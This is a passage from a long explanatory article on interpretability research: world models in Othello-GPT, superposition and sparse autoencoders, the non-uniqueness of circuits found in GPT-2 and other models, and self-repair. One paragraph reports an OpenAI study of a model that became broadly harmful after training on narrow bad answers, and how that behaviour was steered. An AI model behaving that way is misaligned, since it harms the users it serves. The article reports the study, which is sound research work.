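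The version of Othello-GPT that Li's team had trained on random games did much better on the same tests. It scored 0.98 for treating the same board alike and 1.00 for telling different boards apart, and it completed at least 96 per cent of games legally even when many of its moves were replaced. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27 on the first two measures. Whether a network represents the board consistently seems to depend heavily on how much of the game its training data cover.

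### Planets without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked what a network falls back on when it has to learn something new from a few examples. Their main case was planetary motion. Johannes Kepler described planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a force,

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The team trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' next positions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation.

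The researchers then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, and used software to search for the formula that best matched its answers. For five samples of solar systems, the software found five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When the software was instead given the answers of a simple method that received the true positions, velocities and masses, it found Newton's law every time, so neither the data nor the search caused the errors.

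This is good evidence that the network had not learned Newtonian mechanics, but it hardly needed Newtonian mechanics to predict the orbits. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet followed a fixed ellipse, and a network can extend an ellipse without calculating a force. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network did recover the law of gravity after its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) also treats such built-in assumptions as influencing which world model a transformer learns.

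The 2025 team also tested a new set of networks trained on Othello. They made 100 small datasets, giving each board a random label of 0 or 1, and trained a separate copy of each network on each dataset. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for any two sequences of moves that reach the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for this consistency and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game had not improved either score.

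The trained networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. This is compatible with the editing experiments, because a network can compute the board state, use it to find the legal moves and then discard the details. In Li's measurements, the non-linear probe's error rose from 1.7 per cent after the seventh layer to 4.6 per cent after the eighth and last. The final layers may therefore provide a new task with more information about legal moves than about the board.

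### What counts as a world model

The two sides largely accept each other's data but disagree about what counts as a world model. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats Othello-GPT as a compelling example of an internal model. By this standard, a network has a world model if its activations track the state of something outside it and its outputs depend on those activations. Vafa's teams require more, so a network can meet the first standard and fail theirs. In their 2024 tests, the network had to respond consistently to every route into the same state, and in their 2025 tests, it had to use that state when learning new tasks.

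The dispute was still open in 2026. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) accepts that transformers can represent game boards and geographical coordinates, but describes them as "often reactive rather than truly predictive". It cites earlier reports of failures in multi-step causal reasoning and in tracking a changing state.

Evidence from large language models is thinner. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues gave several of them puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it judged all five follow-up statements consistently in only 21 per cent of cases, compared with 53 per cent for the best model. If disagreements were independent, GPT-4 contradicted itself on about 27 per cent of statements. These models are now several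 generations old, and newer ones may be more consistent, but puzzle scores alone could not establish that, because GPT-4 was inconsistent despite a perfect score.

Games still allow tighter tests than language does. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines a family of games on the same board that differ in their starting positions, rules for legal moves and rules for updating the board. The same moves can produce different boards in different games, so researchers can check whether a network trained on several games represents the right board for the one being played.

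None of these experiments directly tests the kind of model Craik described. Othello-GPT needs only the current board to find a legal move, whereas Craik's animal uses its model to try out actions before taking them. To test whether a network does this, researchers would have to decode the board that a possible move would produce before the network has chosen a move, then edit that future board and see whether the choice changes.

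## Whether networks store concepts as directions: sparse autoencoders

Researchers knew what to look for when they decoded Othello-GPT's board, because the game has 64 squares, each in one of three states. Nobody has a comparable list of what a language model represents, and a probe can only test for properties that a researcher has already thought of. Many researchers have hoped to find the others with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that splits activations into parts without using labels. Its design is based on a theory of how networks store concepts.

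### More features than dimensions

Some individual units in a network respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve in an image, but in language models most seem to respond to several unrelated things. To explain this, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, propose that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its activations, and that it can represent more features than the space has dimensions because the directions overlap. They call this *superposition*. In n dimensions, only n directions can all be at right angles to one another, but the number that can be *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with n.

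The smallest useful example has three features in two dimensions. Give each feature a vector of length one, 120 degrees from the others:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores an input by adding the vectors of the features that are present. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of that feature's vector with the total. The dot product of any two different vectors here is cos 120° = −0.5. If only feature 1 is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the last two are *interference*. Replacing negative readings with zero, as many networks do, leaves the correct answer of 1, 0 and 0. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features appear at half strength. If all three are present, the vectors cancel and the network stores nothing.

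Superposition therefore works well only if features are rare. Suppose three features are each present 5 per cent of the time, independently of one another. When at least one is present, the chance that another is present too is about 5 per cent. If each is present half the time, that chance rises to 57 per cent.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze artificial features into fewer dimensions and recover them:

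x′ = max(0, WᵀW x + b)

Here x lists the features, the columns of W are their vectors, and b is an adjustable offset. When five features appeared often, a network with two dimensions stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks without the step that removes negative readings never stored more features than they had dimensions. Elhage and colleagues could check these results because they had made the features themselves, and they say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

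Vision scientists had already used rarity to find hidden components. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field used a method called *sparse coding*, training a program to rebuild small patches of nature photographs by adding together as few patterns as possible from a learned set. The patterns it learned were short edges at particular positions and angles, much like those that excite simple cells in the visual cortex. Physiologists had been recording from such cells for more than thirty years, so Olshausen and Field could compare their patterns with those recordings.

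### How the autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes in an activation vector x from one place in a model. Its first half, the *encoder*, calculates

z = max(0, W_enc x + b_enc)

The vector z is much longer than x, often 32 times as long, and each of its entries is called a *latent*. The second half, the *decoder*, tries to rebuild the original vector:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one latent, so x̂ is a weighted sum of directions. Training adjusts both halves to reduce

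loss = |x − x̂|² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term grows with the reconstruction error and the second with the total activity of the latents, and λ sets the balance between them. Some newer designs enforce sparsity directly. TopK keeps the k most active latents for each input and sets the others to zero, BatchTopK applies a similar limit across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold. If the superposition hypothesis is true and training succeeds, each latent's direction should match one of the model's features.

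The sparsity term can also lead the autoencoder to learn latents that don't match those features. In the three-feature example, features 1 and 2 together produce the vector (0.5, 0.87). Separate latents for the two features can reconstruct this vector with a sparsity penalty of 2λ, but a single latent pointing along it can do so with a penalty of λ. An autoencoder with spare latents therefore reduces its loss by giving a common combination its own latent, as it would a feature.

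Researchers usually use language models to label latents. One model reads the passages that activate a latent most strongly and writes a short description. Another uses the description to guess which passages in a new set activate the latent. In the usual version of this test, half the new passages activate it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

### The results that raised hopes

In 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, and separately Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, trained sparse autoencoders on small transformers. They found latents with clear meanings, including some for DNA sequences and legal language. In May 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. When they set a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its normal maximum, the model's output described the model as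 the bridge. A few weeks later, OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

These autoencoders rebuilt activations fairly well, their latents were easy to label, and changing a latent could change what the model wrote. Bricken's group suggested that a large enough autoencoder might find the model's "true features". But nobody had the kind of independent knowledge of these models' features that Olshausen and Field had of cells in the visual cortex.

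### Whether the same features come back

A list of a model's true features should not depend on how many latents a researcher chooses. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared eight autoencoders, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, for the same layer of GPT-2 small. The researchers inserted latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and checked whether reconstruction improved, which would mean the smaller one had missed something. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close match in the smallest, and adding such unmatched latents usually improved reconstruction.

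Larger autoencoders missed less, but many of their latents combined several concepts. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A language model given the descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time. The parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, but the results still fit the prediction that the sparsity term favours combinations. Leask and colleagues advise choosing an autoencoder's size to suit the task.

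The latents an autoencoder learns also depend on its random starting weights. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only the starting weights. About 30 per cent of the latents were shared between runs.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement in GPT-2. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer and counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. About half the latents reappeared in nearly every run, and about a tenth in almost none. Longer training reduced the unstable share to around 8 per cent but no further. These autoencoders had an eighth as many latents as Paulo and Belrose's and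 were trained on a different model, which may account for some of the difference between the results.

Gerasimov and colleagues also offer the best defence of the method against this problem. Removing the unstable latents harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable latents also lay in much the same *subspace*, or set of dimensions, in every run. An artificial test shows how this can happen. The team made 100 features in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of them to a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly every time, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane.

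In GPT-2, however, the shared subspace is large. The unstable latents spread over roughly 60 per cent of the available dimensions, compared with 80 per cent for the stable ones, so identifying their subspace reveals little about what the model represents in it. Using a better autoencoder architecture seems more practical. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, 12 per cent of latents were unstable with TopK and 4 per cent with JumpReLU, when both reconstructed activations equally well.

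The amount of training data also affects which features reappear. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with references trained on 500 million tokens. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. A latent has the "same counterpart" if matching by encoder and matching by decoder give the same latent in the reference. A "close match" also requires the encoder and decoder cosine similarities to both exceed 0.7.

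| Design | Training tokens | Same counterpart (%) | Close match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5 million | 76 | 28 |
| Standard | 50 million | 85 | 47 |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67 | 2 |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80 | 17 |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83 | 29 |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller sizes, so it is a poor guide to whether an autoencoder has settled on particular features. The agreement in the table may also be inflated. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matching latents have the same index number in both autoencoders. With thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same random weights. If they did, some matches may reflect the shared starting weights rather than the model. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two such autoencoders will converge given enough data,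 but the proof assumes, among other things, that the features are identifiable, meaning that a single set fits best. The seed experiments give reason to doubt this assumption.

### Recovering features that researchers planted

Agreement between runs would not prove that the features are right, since every run could make the same mistake. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested accuracy directly in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026) by creating data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each artificial activation vector from about 20 of them. They trained four kinds of autoencoder on this data, giving each exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time. A researcher studying a real model would have to guess both numbers.

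They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which has the same formula as the R² score for the worm simulation, so a perfect reconstruction scores 1. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the feature's direction.

In the simpler test, where every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. The other three designs recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200), although their explained variance was about 0.67. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to recover the features, so crowding in the data doesn't explain the other designs' failure. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its strict limit on every input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

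In the more realistic test, some features appeared in about 6 per cent of the vectors and others in only about 3 in a million. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. An autoencoder can reach this score while missing most features because the most common 8 per cent supply about 55 per cent of all the activity. It can explain much of the variance with a few hundred correct latents and use the others to approximate the rest.

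Unlike these features, real ones are not independent. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the planted directions. With 20 active latents, its average best cosine similarity was 0.64, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the other three designs. Researchers arguably most want to find rare features, because they can already use probes to test for common, familiar concepts. An autoencoder that finds only common features would be of limited use for discovery.

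### Random baselines

Researchers can't count how many of a real model's features an autoencoder has recovered, so they have judged autoencoders by indirect scores, which mean little without a baseline. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and the latents received label scores similar to those from trained models. Like the untrained Othello network, these transformers preserved some information about their input, and a latent that responds to one word is easy to label even if the network has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the test on a random GPT-2. Label scores could still be high, but the share of stable latents fell sharply, so checking whether latents reappear can reveal a failure that label scores don't detect.

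Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. One baseline had a decoder with fixed random directions. Another had a fixed random encoder, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each latent. In the third, called "soft-frozen", training could change the decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. The table compares these baselines with a fully trained BatchTopK autoencoder that has 73,728 latents, on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

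| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Identifying a concept | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The team scored concepts by picking the one latent that best separated, for example, positive from negative reviews, and measuring how accurately it classified new reviews. They scored editing by replacing some latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". After a perfect edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still outputs French as the language spoken there. The partly random baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, and the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90. The baselines' latents also had sensible labels, such as words for kindness and other positive traits.

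The summary figures somewhat overstate how well the baselines match the trained autoencoder. They use the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline does well on all of them. The editing score averages two parts, changing the chosen fact and leaving others alone, so making no edit would score about 0.5. The random decoder's 0.55 is only slightly better than that. Across several layers and two models, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for identifying concepts, and 20 of 30 for editing.

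The soft-frozen baseline is also only partly random. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a latent has almost no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 to a given feature, but a looser alignment might be enough to pass these tests. Their stricter version partly answers this objection. It keeps each direction at a similarity of at least 0.95 to its starting point, so the similarity to a feature can reach only about 0.31, yet the baseline still scored 0.68 for editing concepts and 0.64 for identifying them.

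Training clearly improves an autoencoder, but an interpretability score of 0.90 is weak evidence that it has found true features when a largely random set of directions can score 0.87. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. They have not tried the baselines on related tools. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) lists several, including *transcoders*, which learn to predict the output of part of a model from its input. On real activations, TopK lost the clear advantage it had on artificial data, and its partly random versions stayed competitive.

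Label scores also depend on the scoring procedure. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied that procedure and left the latents unchanged. For one common scoring method on a small model, the random choice of example passages accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in scores, and the design of the autoencoder for less than 7 per cent. For three of the four methods tested, the ten best-scoring latents from one set of passages overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as chance would predict. Averages over many latents were steadier, but the average for the most reliable method still ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 across four collections of text, a spread as wide as the gap between 0.87 and 0.90.

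### Practical tests and a narrower use

If latents correspond to a model's real concepts, they should help with practical tasks. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers built from latents with ordinary probes on more than 100 datasets, including difficult cases with few examples or wrong labels. The classifiers built from latents did better on some datasets but had no consistent advantage. In March that year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary probes were better than latents at detecting harmful requests, especially those unlike the training data. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

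These comparisons favour probes in one respect, because a probe learns from labelled examples of the concept it has to detect. That advantage should shrink on unfamiliar requests, where a latent that represented harmful intent in general should do well. DeepMind's result therefore suggests that the autoencoder had not isolated such a latent.

Some defenders answer that researchers should use autoencoders to find concepts that nobody has thought to label. In 2025 Rajiv Movva, Kenny Peng and colleagues used them to generate hypotheses about collections of text, such as what makes people click on a headline. They selected latents that predicted the outcome, had a language model describe them, and tested the descriptions on new data. Researchers at OpenAI used an autoencoder to study a model that had become broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad answers. They found a latent associated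 with morally dubious characters, and changing the model's activations along the latent's direction increased or reduced the harmful behaviour.

This use avoids the most serious problems because the evidence comes from the later test. An unstable or badly labelled latent will waste a researcher's time, but it shouldn't lead to a false conclusion if the test is sound. The autoencoder can also miss most of a model's features and still suggest a few good ideas. An auditor who wants to show that a model contains *no* dangerous feature can't rely on it this way, because the autoencoder may have missed one.

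### Testing superposition itself

Most of these results show how well sparse autoencoders work and provide little evidence about the theory. Korznikov and colleagues built superposition into their artificial data, and three of the four autoencoders still missed nearly all the features, so poor results on a language model are no evidence that superposition is false. Readable latents are only weak evidence that it is true, because random networks and partly random autoencoders produce them too.

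The theory also combines two claims, that networks represent features as directions and that they represent more features than they have dimensions. Othello-GPT supports only the first. Two directions can distinguish the three possible states of a square, so the board's 64 squares need at most 128 directions, fewer than the network's 512 dimensions.

The second claim is hard to doubt for token vectors. GPT-2 small has a vector for each of about 50,000 tokens but only 768 dimensions, so the vectors must overlap. It is much less certain that the model also stores the more abstract features it computes in later layers as overlapping vectors. Some of those features may not be single directions. Leask and colleagues cite work in which a group of GPT-2's latents traced out a circle for the days of the week, much like the ring in the fly's compass. Autoencoders could divide such a circle in many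 equally good ways, which would explain some of the disagreement between runs.

Counting features also requires a definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered several and tentatively chose a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote its own unit. Researchers can't apply this definition to GPT-2 by examining GPT-2 alone, because it depends on what a sufficiently large network would do.

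Intervening on stored vectors can't determine the number of features either. In the three-feature example, w₁ = −(w₂ + w₃), so strengthening feature 1 changes the activations in the same way as weakening features 2 and 3. To distinguish the two descriptions, researchers would have to trace how later parts of the network use the vector. If one later unit responds to feature 1 and others respond to features 2 and 3, the two dimensions contain three features.

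## Whether a circuit found in a network is the only explanation

To find out how later parts of a network use a stored vector, researchers look for a *circuit*, a subset of the network's components that they claim carries out a particular computation. They test the claim by interfering with those components. If the circuit passes this test, its components affect the network's behaviour, but a different circuit in the same network may pass too.

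### How researchers find and score a circuit

The standard example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the team measured how far the model's score for "Mary" exceeded its score for "John".

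The simplest intervention is *ablation*, in which researchers set a component's output to zero or to its average over many inputs. *Activation patching* is more selective and takes three runs. Researchers first run the model on the original sentence and save its activations. They then run it on a corrupted sentence, such as one in which Anna gives the drink and neither name is repeated. In the third run, they copy one component's activation from one sentence into the other. Suppose Mary leads by 4 points in the original run and by 0 in the corrupted one. If copying one head's original activation into the corrupted run gives Mary a 3-point lead, that head restores three quarters of the effect.

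As with engram cells, researchers can test whether a component is sufficient by restoring it in a corrupted run, or whether it is necessary by corrupting it in a good run. If either of two heads can supply the answer, corrupting one changes nothing, but restoring either one brings the answer back. If the model needs both heads, corrupting one destroys the answer, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

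Wang's team identified a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven groups. Some heads detect that John appears twice, others steer attention away from John, and *name movers* copy the remaining name to the output. When the team ablated all the other heads, the circuit kept about 87 per cent of the model's preference for Mary over John, a measure of *faithfulness*. The team also tested whether the circuit was complete and whether each head was needed, and acknowledged that the scores showed gaps in their explanation.

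Searching by hand is slow, so later methods treat the model as a graph in which each *edge* carries one component's output to another. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges by one common count. In 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues released ACDC, which works backwards from the output, replaces each edge's signal with the corrupted version, and deletes the edge if the output probabilities barely change. Researchers then usually report two scores for what remains:

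sufficiency = accuracy when only the circuit's edges carry the original signal

necessity = accuracy when only the circuit's edges carry the corrupted signal

A good circuit scores high on sufficiency and low on necessity.

A circuit's score also depends on which edges are counted as part of it. Many researchers keep every outgoing edge of a chosen component, including edges that their method rejected. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that this practice raised accuracy from about 12 to about 97 per cent for one set of edges in a model with 1.4 billion weights. A high score may therefore come more from the rejected edges than from the circuit itself.

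### Attribution graphs

In March 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced *attribution graphs*, which trace features instead of heads. They built a *replacement model* in which transcoders take the place of the original model's MLPs. Left to itself, the replacement chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. For each prompt they therefore fixed the attention patterns to those of the original run and added *error terms*:

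error = the MLP's real output − the transcoders' prediction

The corrected replacement matches the original model's output on that prompt exactly, and the team can calculate each feature's direct effect on later features by multiplication. The graph shows the strongest of these effects. When Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas through features for Texas to Austin. The team then replaced the Texas features with California ones in the original model, and it answered Sacramento.

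That intervention is better evidence than the exact match, because the error terms guarantee a match however little the transcoders explain. Each error term enters the graph as an unexplained input, and because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph doesn't show why each head attended where it did. Anthropic's researchers estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and said that even the successful ones captured only a small part of the computation.

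### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data could determine its value. If an experimenter can measure only the sum of two numbers, neither number is identifiable. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the accepted tests. Nobody can check this for a language model by listing every possible circuit, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did so for very small networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*.

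Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The team ran every possible subset of the network by itself and found 85 subsets, or circuits, that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each neuron as a logic gate consistent with its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid sets of labels each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

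Two imaginary neurons illustrate how this can happen.

| Inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | OR | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A researcher who labels a neuron as a gate must choose the activation above which it counts as "on". Either neuron is an OR gate with a cut-off of 0.5 and an AND gate with a cut-off of 2.5. XOR is true when OR is true and AND is false. A researcher can therefore call neuron 1 the OR gate and neuron 2 the AND gate, or the reverse, and both accounts fit every recording.

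Causal interventions did not determine which algorithm this network used or where. Méloux and colleagues also started from a formula, such as "OR but not AND", and looked for neurons that might hold its intermediate values. To test a candidate for OR, they could run the network on 0, 0 and copy in the candidate's activation from a run on 0, 1. The formula now gives 1, so the network should too. They accepted a candidate only if every such swap had the predicted result. Both formulas they tried on this network passed, in a total of 159 different placements.

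Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. These totals somewhat overstate how much the explanations differ, because two circuits that differ by one edge count separately. XOR also has only four possible inputs, which constrain an explanation much less than thousands of sentences would. Training a network to compute up to four gates at once reduced the number of explanations. But when the team trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

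### Different circuits in one language model

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searched GPT-2 small for alternative circuits for the indirect-object task. The search program learned which edges to keep and set all the others to zero, and in later searches it was penalised for reusing edges. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, always scored the right name above the other one. They shared 96 edges, while two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. Across twenty searches, the circuits used 7,382 different edges, and only 11 of those appeared in every circuit.

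Passing the usual tests doesn't make a circuit unique. Chen and colleagues go further and conclude that GPT-2 contains many mechanisms for the task, all active in normal use, but their own figures make that doubtful. When they removed the first circuit, the second lost only 96 edges, yet accuracy fell to 46 per cent, about the same as guessing. An independent second mechanism should have kept working. The 11 shared edges alone gave over 90 per cent accuracy.

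A search of this kind may also assemble a procedure that the full model doesn't use. The smallest circuit has three edges and is right 86.7 per cent of the time. It runs from the input through the first MLP to one late attention head, then to the output. Wang's team found that this head lowers the score of names it attends to. The three-edge circuit gives the head no information about where to attend, so the head presumably attends equally to every word and lowers the score of John, the repeated name, twice as much as Mary's. That would usually leave Mary ahead of John without most of the steps that Wang's team described.

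Chen and colleagues could not find an accurate circuit for the whole task without those three edges. They succeeded only after splitting the sentences into two sets, one where the right name comes first and one where it comes second. But within each set, a circuit can find the right name by its position, without detecting which name is repeated.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) examined small groups of neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The models answered two-step questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, where the intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question, such as who the main character is. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer. Replacing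 12 random neurons never had this effect.

Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The smallest subset that changed the answer contained one to eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed the answer (3 of 10 for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma).

Two such subsets need not be two mechanisms. Yavuz found that the neurons' effects roughly add up. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the right answer's lead by one point. Any five can then overturn a lead of four, so two separate groups of five would each be enough. Overturning a lead of eight takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must overlap. Consistent with this account, separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a lead below four, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead, although Yavuz chose that cutoff after seeing some of the data.

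### Whether different circuits do the same thing

Two of the 2026 papers seem to disagree about whether different circuits are interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, on a copying task. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model had to supply the target. The team ran ACDC on prompts with words of different frequencies to extract 75 circuits. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, as if the models handled the two kinds of words separately.

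They tested this by starting with the edges common to all conditions and adding those found for only one frequency. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 points on words of that frequency and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other frequencies was 81 to 97 per cent of the gain on the original one. The edges therefore helped with copying in general. The team also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token. In those models, edges found for one rule gave no benefit on the other, so the test can detect a difference in mechanism.

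*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied seven choices that researchers make when looking for a circuit, including the search method, the type of ablation and the score. It used GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task. Of the combinations of published options, 7,561 yielded a usable circuit. A fixed rule converted each circuit into a statement about its size and main location. The statements for two circuits differed 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers.

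Much of this disagreement concerned size. Among circuits of equal size, 27 per cent of pairs gave different statements, compared with 42 per cent for random circuits. But Mahale also found that circuits did not succeed on the same examples, using

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The circuits agreed on whether they got an example right about 60.3 per cent of the time. Chance would give about 59.7 per cent, so κ is only 0.015. Mahale takes this as evidence that the circuits are not interchangeable.

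| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Words in the prompts | Seven choices about the analysis |
| Overlap between circuits | 37 to 79% on average, depending on the model | 4% for the median pair |
| Accuracy | At least 80% of the full model's, except in the smallest model | From 51 to 95%, rising with circuit size |

Differences in design could account for much of the conflict. Bayat Makou and colleagues used the same method and the same rule for choosing how much to prune throughout. Mahale combined methods that define a component's importance differently, so less agreement should be expected between the resulting circuits. A third of Mahale's circuits also had only ten edges and were right about half the time, which is close to chance, so they can't be expected to succeed on the same examples.

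Poor accuracy can't fully explain the low values of κ, which stayed below 0.05 even for large, accurate circuits. Mahale's random seed chose the test prompts, and this may also have lowered κ. If circuits with different seeds were compared on different prompts, κ would be close to zero whatever the circuits were doing. Bayat Makou's team report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of examples, but two unrelated circuits that are each right 92 per cent of the time would agree on 85 per cent by chance (0.92² + 0.08²). Their evidence for a shared mechanism therefore comes from the transfer tests, which covered circuits found by one method on narrow tasks. Running the same tests on Mahale's more accurate circuits would show whether the result extends to circuits found by different methods.

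### When the rest of the system compensates

The effect of removing a part may not reveal what the part was doing, although all these tests assume that it does. When Wang's team ablated all the name movers at once, Mary's lead fell by only about 5 per cent, because other heads that had contributed little took over. Chen and colleagues report a similar problem with their three edges. Removing any one from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, which on its own would suggest that none of them mattered, but removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent.

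In 2024 Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda studied this *self-repair* in several families of language model by ablating individual heads on ordinary text. The models often lost less than the head had directly contributed, though the repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one prompt to another. Part of the repair needs no backup component, because a model rescales its final vector to a standard size before scoring the possible next tokens. Removing a head's contribution can shorten the vector, so rescaling makes everything left in it count for more. If the other components favour the right answer by 6 points and the vector shrinks by a tenth, rescaling increases their contribution to about 6.7. Rushing and Nanda found that rescaling could make up for up to 30 per cent of a head's direct effect.

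An intervention can also make a part look more important than it is. In 2015 Timothy Otchy, Bence Ölveczky and colleagues studied Nif, a brain area in zebra finches that sends signals to HVC, which controls song. Silencing Nif temporarily with a drug badly disrupted the birds' songs, but when the researchers destroyed Nif permanently, the songs recovered within days. Recordings from HVC showed that suddenly losing input from Nif disturbed HVC's own activity, which returned towards normal as the song recovered. HVC could evidently produce the song without Nif, but not immediately after losing its input.

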